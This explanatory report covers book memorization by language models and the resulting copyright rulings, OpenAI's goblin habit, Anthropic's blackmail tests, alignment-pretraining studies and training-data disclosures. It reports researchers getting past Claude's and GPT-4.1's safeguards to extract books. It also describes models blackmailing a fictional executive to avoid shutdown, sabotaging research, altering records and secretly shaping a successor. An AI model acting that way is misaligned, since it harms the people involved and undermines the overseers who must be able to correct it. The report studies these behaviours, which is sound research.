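| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed from model to model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and two whose copyright has expired. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

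GPT-4.1 comes closest to OpenAI's description, but the figure of 4 percent of *Harry Potter*, which is still about 3,200 words, understates what it has memorized. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

All four models are now old, and their developers may have since reduced memorization or strengthened the safeguards. Only a reduction in memorization would make OpenAI's statement more accurate, because a filter that stops a model from reproducing a book doesn't change what its weights contain.

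### What courts have decided

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers, within a week of each other, on whether a model that has memorized text is legally a copy of that text.

GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI replied that its models learn only general patterns and don't store specific training data, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The judges found that models 4 and 4o contained the lyrics, and that the match between the lyrics and the output was too long to be a coincidence.

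OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the ruling rests on a misunderstanding, because OpenAI's models store no copies that could simply be retrieved. This claim is narrower than the one on the help page. It could be true of a model that reproduces a text only after an elaborate prompt, although Ahmed and colleagues mention the GEMA case as one in which simple prompts were enough. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case tracker by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice is also due to clarify the relevant rules in a case from Hungary, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal information service of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

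The same Munich chamber went further in July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, whose model generates music. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reproduces the court's press release. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, and Suno's model produced recognizable versions of six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno argued that its weights contained only learned patterns and that GEMA's prompts had steered the model towards the originals. The judges replied that the prompts had specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. The *Harry Potter* result is convincing for the same reason, since whatever the prompt doesn't supply must come from the model. The court held that the memorized works in the model were themselves copies, and that the German exception for text and data mining didn't cover them. This judgment isn't final either.

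In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of using millions of its images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability AI agreed to block the prompts in question. The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" when Stability AI made it available in the UK. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that such a copy could be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she ruled for Stability AI because the model doesn't "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against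 Getty Images*).

This is too strong as a general statement about image models, given the near-copies of training pictures that Dai and Gifford mention. The judgment conflicts less with the Munich ruling than it seems to, because the German judges compared the output with the original lyrics, while the English court had no claim about output left to decide. A model can also memorize nine famous lyrics but hardly any of millions of agency photographs.

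Getty has permission to appeal. The High Court called the legal question novel and said the appeal had a real prospect of success (The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody has made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). If the judges agree, how much a model memorizes might not matter. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced a 2026 hearing at the Court of Appeal.

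American judges have mostly considered memorization through the models' output. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a comparison of the rulings by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that an expert in Kadrey's case against Meta couldn't get any Llama model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. This fits Cooper and colleagues' measurements for *Sandman Slim* and most of the other plaintiffs' books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Coates's book. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a model may legally be a derivative work of some books but not others. They consider class actions a poor fit for such claims because the answer can differ even between two books by the same author.

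### Patterns, facts and passages

OpenAI's 2024 explanation was more complete than its current one. In it, OpenAI conceded that a model may on rare occasions repeat "expressive content", and that this is more likely with text that appears often in the training data. An OpenAI leaflet from October 2024 likewise says that models "may occasionally repeat widely quoted content". The 2025 help page omits this exception. The closest it comes is a statement in the privacy section that ChatGPT may give personal information about people whose details appear several times on the public internet.

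In 2024 OpenAI also called such repetition "a failure of the machine learning process". It is a failure for developers, but training is designed to reduce the model's error, and memorizing a much-repeated text does that. Developers therefore have to work against this objective by removing duplicates before training or penalizing repetition later.

The word "patterns" is also misleading because models store particular facts too. It is a pattern in the language that "right" often follows "instead of turning left, she turned". But a model that can say where Anya Briar Forger worked has stored the fact that she worked for Meta Platforms, even if it can't recite the sentence that stated it. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter measures knowledge of this kind.

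A model can also retell a lot of material that falls between a general pattern and a memorized page. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, none of the output after the opening counted as a match. The model wrote its own version of the book's first scene, in which Ser Waymar faces the Others with his sword raised in the cold. The characters, setting and fight come from the novel, but the sentences are new. OpenAI's comparison with a teacher describes this kind of retelling well.

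## Goblins and blackmail: two developers explain a strange behaviour

OpenAI's help page explains training in general terms. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a more specific account of how one strange behaviour had got into their models. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional executive in tests.

Explaining a behavior by its training means claiming that the model would have behaved differently if that part of the training had been different and the rest the same. Retraining without the suspected cause is often as impractical as retraining without a single document, so developers mostly rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether the behavior is most common where the suspected cause was strongest, and whether rival explanations predict the same observations.

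### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the habit to GPT-5.1, though it may have begun earlier. In November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

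The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the conversation. The instructions for the Nerdy personality were to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

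This measurement rules out a general internet trend as the cause, since a trend would have spread more evenly. It doesn't show whether the habit came from the instructions or the training, because any model told to be playful may write about goblins more often. OpenAI suspected the training because the habit had grown from one release to the next.

Part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with those words. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about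 half.

Comparing answers to the same task is a good control because it rules out differences between tasks as the explanation for the goblins. It doesn't show whether the word itself raised the reward or whether answers with goblins were more playful throughout. OpenAI could have told these explanations apart by editing the goblins out of an answer and scoring it again, but it reports no such test. It also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness would favor creatures.

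### Goblins without the instructions

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. To find out why, it tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions had tripled from 30 to 90 mentions per 10,000 answers, the rate without them might have tripled from 1 to 3.

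OpenAI found that the habit's rate rose in parallel in Nerdy conversations and in other conversations, and infers that it transferred from the Nerdy ones to the rest. This is plausible, given how much training on Betley and colleagues' 208 bird names changed a model's other answers. But something else, such as another reward for lively metaphors, could have increased both rates.

OpenAI also suggests that a feedback loop strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as finetuning examples. If the reward has made the word "goblin" more common in those answers, the next round of finetuning teaches it directly. OpenAI searched the finetuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't report how much these examples added to the habit.

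In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the habit was in the weights by then and no longer depended on the instructions. For Codex, OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

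Training a model without the reward would properly test the explanation. But OpenAI changed the reward and the finetuning data together, so even if such a model stops mentioning goblins, the result won't show how much each contributed.

### The executive's affair

Anthropic tried to explain a more serious behavior. In 2025, its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at Summit Bridge, a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to take the model offline, and implied that he was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of the test scenarios. Models from other developers sometimes did the same. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment because the model was acting as an agent, meaning it could use tools such as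 email rather than only chat.

The scenario was designed to be striking. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The emails read like the opening of a thriller, which might be why a model that continues text would blackmail Johnson.

In the technical post that explains the behavior, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

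1. Anthropic's training in good behavior was rewarding blackmail, or something like it, by accident.
2. Other parts of the later training, such as those that teach skills, had spread bad habits to situations like this one.
3. The safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. On this account, the model treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on how its pretraining texts portrayed AI.

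### The evidence for pretraining

In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude. The difference suggests that safety training had become attached to the Claude character, and that the model behaved worse as other characters.

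Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about good behavior. The versions that behaved better beforehand still did afterward, and even the version without the documents improved. If the rewards had been teaching the model to misbehave, that version should have become worse.

That result is evidence against accidental rewards in the safety training, but it is much weaker evidence about other training. The experiment used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it would have missed ruthlessness learned from, for example, rewards for completing coding tasks.

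The blackmail rate before any remedy, 65 percent in the experiments with new documents, is better evidence on this point. The models in those experiments apparently had only a small amount of general finetuning after pretraining, without Claude 4's full reinforcement learning. If so, blackmail was common before rewards for skills could have taught it. But the finetuning transcripts came from Anthropic's production training, so they could have passed on habits from another model, as OpenAI's reused answers may have done with goblins.

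### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues thought the model had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, where many of them behave badly. To change these expectations, they generated stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then finetuned it on general chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories.

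A larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good "mental health", for instance by staying calm in difficult conversations, cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories was responsible, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

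These experiments show that text resembling pretraining data can change how a model acts in the blackmail test. They don't show that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, because the researchers added good stories and never removed bad ones. Another of their remedies illustrates why a successful fix doesn't identify the cause. They finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior in three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent, but it doesn't follow that Claude had misbehaved because it had too little practice in giving advice.

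Like the other successful remedies, the advice explained the reasons for good behavior. When the researchers finetuned the same model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passed up a chance to misbehave, the rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent, although the scenarios closely resembled the tests. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

Passing the original test is also weak evidence about the cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In a later study of simulated workplaces, Anthropic described agents that altered records or hid a code change.

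### No document traced

Neither of Anthropic's posts identifies a pretraining document that contributed to the blackmail, but the claim about the cause became more definite as it spread. The technical post calls science fiction the most likely source of the model's expectations. On X, Anthropic said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* then reported that Anthropic had traced the behavior to the model's training data.

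Researchers could look for such documents with influence functions, as Grosse and colleagues did for an earlier model's answer about being shut down. The most influential passage they found was science fiction, but they studied a different model and a different behavior. And if thousands of stories teach the same lesson, researchers might not be able to identify a cause even from a good list of influential documents.

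### Blackmailers who are human

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the blogger Simon Lermen criticized it in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026). Lermen uses "hyperstition" for the claim that writing about misaligned AI makes real AI misaligned. Lermen accepts that a model's behavior comes partly from characters in its pretraining texts, but objects to the more specific claim that those characters were evil AIs.

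In the comments, Lermen offered two other explanations that fit Anthropic's results. The model might have learned blackmail from stories about people, then played a disgruntled employee in a scenario full of hints toward blackmail. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power, and it might have used its general knowledge to identify blackmail as a way to get it. In either case, training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed the original cause.

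One commenter replied that Lermen was confusing the cause of the behavior with its cure. Additional finetuning could be the best remedy even if the behavior came from pretraining, so the success of the advice chats didn't count against Anthropic's account. The stories at least showed that what a model learns before finetuning still affects its behavior afterwards. The commenter conceded that role-playing and the contrived scenario were probably large factors too. Lermen answered that the results were compatible with Anthropic's theory, but that this wasn't enough to present it as true.

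Lermen is right about the evidence for evil AIs in particular, but the commenter is right about pretraining in general, especially given the 65 percent rate. Anthropic's name test doesn't settle the matter, because a model that plays an AI with an unfamiliar name could still draw on stories about human employees.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the idea that the source can be human. It describes finetuning models on 6,000 stories about human characters and then testing the assistant, the character a chat model plays by default. The assistant took on traits of the characters, more so when they resembled it. In one example, helpful characters responded to a certain trigger by talking about bees, while dismissive ones talked about crows. The assistant, being helpful, started talking about bees. If this also happens in pretraining, an obvious villain might affect a helpful assistant less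 than a loyal employee who resorts to blackmail under pressure.

Lermen also worried that Anthropic's explanation would shift the blame to people who write about the dangers of AI, and some readers did take it that way. Thubron (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that Elon Musk responded, "So it was Yud's fault?", a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Musk added, "Maybe me too." Lermen argues that a company that knowingly trains on such texts is responsible for the result.

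### Pretraining with less talk of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested how writing about AI affects models by varying how much of it they learned from. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens of selected material.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings in a bad light, which made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. They trained two more models on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent of invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. The AIs in these documents behaved well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

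The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Some scenarios came from articles on AI safety, and the invented documents for the two added-text models described similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any finetuning.

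| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, even on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since adding more of them made little difference, and none in the textbook scenarios. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent both suggest little overall leaning either way.

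Removing text about AI helped, and this result best supports Anthropic's account. But the filter removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI along with the hostile kind, so the improvement doesn't show that stories about evil AIs were responsible. A single training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

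The effects partly survived finetuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finetuned model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained with added good examples. The model trained with added bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away once a model has learned a clear concept of it.

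In a comment on Lermen's post, a team member called self-fulfilling misalignment a real phenomenon but said it was unclear whether it was the most important risk. *Special Persona Training* reports a related experiment by the same organization, Geodesic Research. The researchers trained a model on half a billion tokens of stories about benevolent, angelic beings, then told it that it was one of them. The results were "mildly positive".

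### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training.

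On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three copies were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI concludes that the effect fades as the tests become less like the documents, and that further reinforcement learning has a larger effect on behavior. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also considers pretraining a minority influence on a model's alignment.

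Blackmail was an exception. On a version of Anthropic's scenario, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, as Anthropic's account would predict. But the copy trained on bad examples did at least as well as the one trained on neither, which the simple version of the account would not predict. OpenAI speculates that documents about AI misbehavior, whether or not the AI in them misbehaves, may help the model learn good behavior later by making the subject more prominent in it. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which the models did not improve during reinforcement learning.

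The experiment is a limited test of Anthropic's claim. All three copies had already learned from an ordinary corpus that included many hostile robots, so a few hundred million more tokens about them may have taught the model little. And 340 million tokens may have been too few for the good examples to have an effect.

### What each developer could repeat

OpenAI suspected that one reward in a recent stage of training had caused the behaviour. It knew when it had used the reward and could compare the scores the reward gave to different answers to the same task. It could also run a controlled experiment by repeating that stage from the same weights without the reward, though the published account doesn't report one.

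Anthropic suspects the cause is a theme that runs through the whole corpus. To remove it, someone would first have to decide which texts count as part of that theme. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged nearly a tenth of their data, and a filter for Lermen's alternative explanation would also have to flag stories about human blackmailers. Anthropic would then have to pretrain a large model from scratch. Reflection's Beam model trained on about 43 times as many tokens as Tice and colleagues' models, and each token took more computation.

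Smaller models make the experiment affordable, but they can't yet carry out blackmail. Tice and colleagues gave their models simple two-way choices instead of an inbox they could use to blackmail someone, because the models couldn't work as agents. They have released the models, which differ only in their training text about AI, and suggest using data attribution on them to find which documents affect behavior most.

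## What developers publish about their training data

OpenAI could look for the source of the goblins in its models' output because it had the rewards, the training runs and the finetuning data. Everyone else depends on what a developer publishes, whether it does so voluntarily or because a law requires it.

### A falling transparency score

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers on 100 indicators. For each indicator, a company earns a point by publishing a particular piece of information, such as the size of its training data. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

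The drop overstates the change in what companies disclose. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and several became stricter. The list of companies also changed, and the new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition but not for the 2025 one, so the researchers searched public documents instead. But part of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

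Training data has been among the most opaque areas in every edition. Five indicators cover its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can access or replicate it. Companies earned an average of 15 percent of the points on these indicators, and eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

### Two disclosures from OpenAI

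A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level" summary of their training data. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup counts twelve types of required information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain synthetic data, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

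OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Its one sentence on processing mentions "a variety of techniques" that improve performance and accuracy. A reader couldn't tell from it whether a model was trained mostly on web pages or mostly on text written by other models.

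The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary for each model, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Act's preamble describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", because its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts, which cover general information, data sources and data processing. In the processing part, providers are asked to explain how they respect opt-outs from data mining and remove illegal content. This part has no questions about proportions or training order, but providers can add other information about processing in an optional box at the end.

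That box contains "N/A" in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rest of the seven-page document is much more informative than the page for California.

| | Summary for California | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All OpenAI systems | One model and its later releases |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | More than 10 trillion tokens of text alone |
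| Datasets named | None | Common Crawl |
| Filtering | "A variety of techniques" | Several kinds of filter, without criteria or amounts removed |
| Mixing proportions | None | None |
| Training order | None | None |
| Text generated by models | Used | Used, with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the generators |

The top box on the form starts at 10 trillion tokens, and the next covers 1 billion to 10 trillion. Olmo 3, with 5.5 trillion tokens, would fall in the same box as a model trained on 10,000 novels.

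The template also calls for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources". The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version. Knowing the version would let outsiders examine the same pages and see, for example, how old the copies of Wikipedia were.

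The two OpenAI documents also seem inconsistent about when data collection began. For California, the company states that it began collecting data in about 2018. The EU summary dates the collection of crawled material from March 2013 to May 2026, which starts before OpenAI existed. The earlier date probably refers to snapshots that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin also grades developers' summaries of their training data. In early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that should have had one but apparently didn't. GPT-6 Astra's summary had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for Apertus, a public Swiss model, had an A and an A+. These grades measure how well a provider answers the template's questions, and only 17 of the 242 criteria that Blankvoort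 and colleagues developed concern data processing. Bria AI's summary for an image model earned an A for usefulness partly because the company used only licensed data, which the template has few questions about. Even a perfect summary might not explain how the model's sources were combined.

The Commission can now enforce the rule. In late August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests should lead to more summaries, but these will cover the same questions.

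### Filters, proportions and order

A list of sources is little help in predicting what a model will learn from them, because that also depends on the rest of the mixture. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored much less from useful biographies when the training data also included junk ones. Two developers could therefore publish the same list of sources and have models that recall very different amounts.

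Filtering training data can also change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues' model chose fewer misaligned actions when they removed most text about AI. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "filtered for quality and safety" whether its filter removes such text.

The order of training data probably matters more between stages than within pretraining, since developers normally shuffle the pretraining corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, for example, recalled far more when they mixed questions into pretraining than when they added them afterwards.

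Some technical reports describe these steps. The Olmo 3 report by Ettinger and colleagues explains how the developers removed duplicates and sorted web pages by topic and quality. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and compared the results. The developers of the Korean model KORMo state that about 69 percent of their Korean text is synthetic. They could also report how each choice affected their scores, as they did for attention between documents.

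### Text that models write for other models

Developers increasingly have models rewrite existing documents or generate new ones before training. This helps because a model can recall a fact much more easily when the fact appears in several wordings. OpenAI says it generates data for GPT-6 Astra in domains, languages and tasks where specialized training data is scarce.

Generated text can also join facts from separate documents. Suppose a developer asks an older model to write quiz questions based on a page that says John Lennon performed "Imagine". The older model might write "Which artist married the singer of Imagine?" and answer "Yoko Ono", using knowledge of the marriage stored in its weights. The new corpus then contains a document that links the song directly to Ono. A model trained on it can answer the two-hop question by recall alone, because the older model had already combined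 the two facts.

Results on real facts are harder to interpret when outsiders can't check the training data. Gemini 3 Pro answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without written reasoning, but nobody outside Google can check whether generated text in its training data had already combined some of those facts. Karmim and colleagues found that such text can help a model a great deal with questions about the people it mentions.

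Habits can pass from one model to another the same way. GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, helped to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had started filtering out creature words by then, so Astra may not have picked up the habit. The summary doesn't give the amount of synthetic data. If 1 percent of 10 trillion tokens were synthetic, that would be 100 billion tokens, roughly 40 times what Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute to Olmo 3's corpus.

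The California law may not cover all such text. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics" of the original. That definition fits an invented table of customers better than a rewritten encyclopedia article, which also keeps the original's facts.

### What developers withhold

Developers' accounts are incomplete for three reasons. They withhold some information, they have never measured some, and some of it nobody can measure yet.

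Legal risk is an obvious motive for withholding details. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their data, and note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. The summaries fit this explanation, since the AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of them mentioned any data source then at issue in a lawsuit over AI training.

Competition is another motive for withholding details. IBM earned all 34 points for information about how it built its model, including data and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a company's choice. But IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing. It estimated the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family at $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than outscoring competitors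 on benchmarks.

Developers have serious reasons to keep their training data secret. Leading models have broadly similar designs, so the choice and mixture of data is a large part of what distinguishes them. Finding a good mixture takes many expensive experiments, and a competitor could copy a published one almost for free. If only one company disclosed its mixture, it would bear the whole competitive loss while everyone shared the benefit. Publishing which sites a developer crawls and what its filters let through would also make it easier to plant false documents, and a precise description of a filter for dangerous biology would point to the material it removes. Conversations with users can't be published without violating their privacy.

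These are good arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker ones against giving an outside auditor confidential access or publishing a single number, such as the share of generated text. Security also doesn't always require secrecy. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, but Wan and colleagues found that both companies adequately describe how they protect their model weights from theft.

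### What nobody has measured

Developers also lack answers that they could in principle obtain. For example, Anthropic's researchers don't know which feature of their stories about well-behaved AIs improved their model's behavior. Finding out would take more training runs, each with a different feature removed, and developers seldom use computing power to explain a problem they have already fixed.

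None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports scores on. Measuring the overlap mostly means searching the training data, so a company may know the figure and prefer not to publish it, or it may never have looked, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### When nothing is withheld

Fully open models show what remains unknown even when the developer hides nothing, but they are still rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the full data recipe, although anyone could download most of the models. Fully open releases are no longer limited to small models, however. In September a university institute in Abu Dhabi released a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, along with their code, training data and methodology, according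 to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026).

OLMo is the best-studied family of models with published training data. Its developer also publishes the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. These releases have let researchers answer questions they couldn't test on GPT-6 Astra. Merullo and colleagues used the corpus and checkpoints to relate recall to how often names occur together, and OLMoTrace lets any user check whether a phrase in an answer appears in the data.

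When a model's training data is public, researchers can find documents that state an answer, but they still can't reliably tell which ones the model learned it from. No one has explained why unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medical questions less in OLMo 3 7B than in the other models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, though anyone can download OLMo's corpus.

Even developers with full access to their own data can't fully explain their models' behavior. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Researchers have since learned to interpret many individual neurons, but they can't yet tell which training documents gave a neuron its role.
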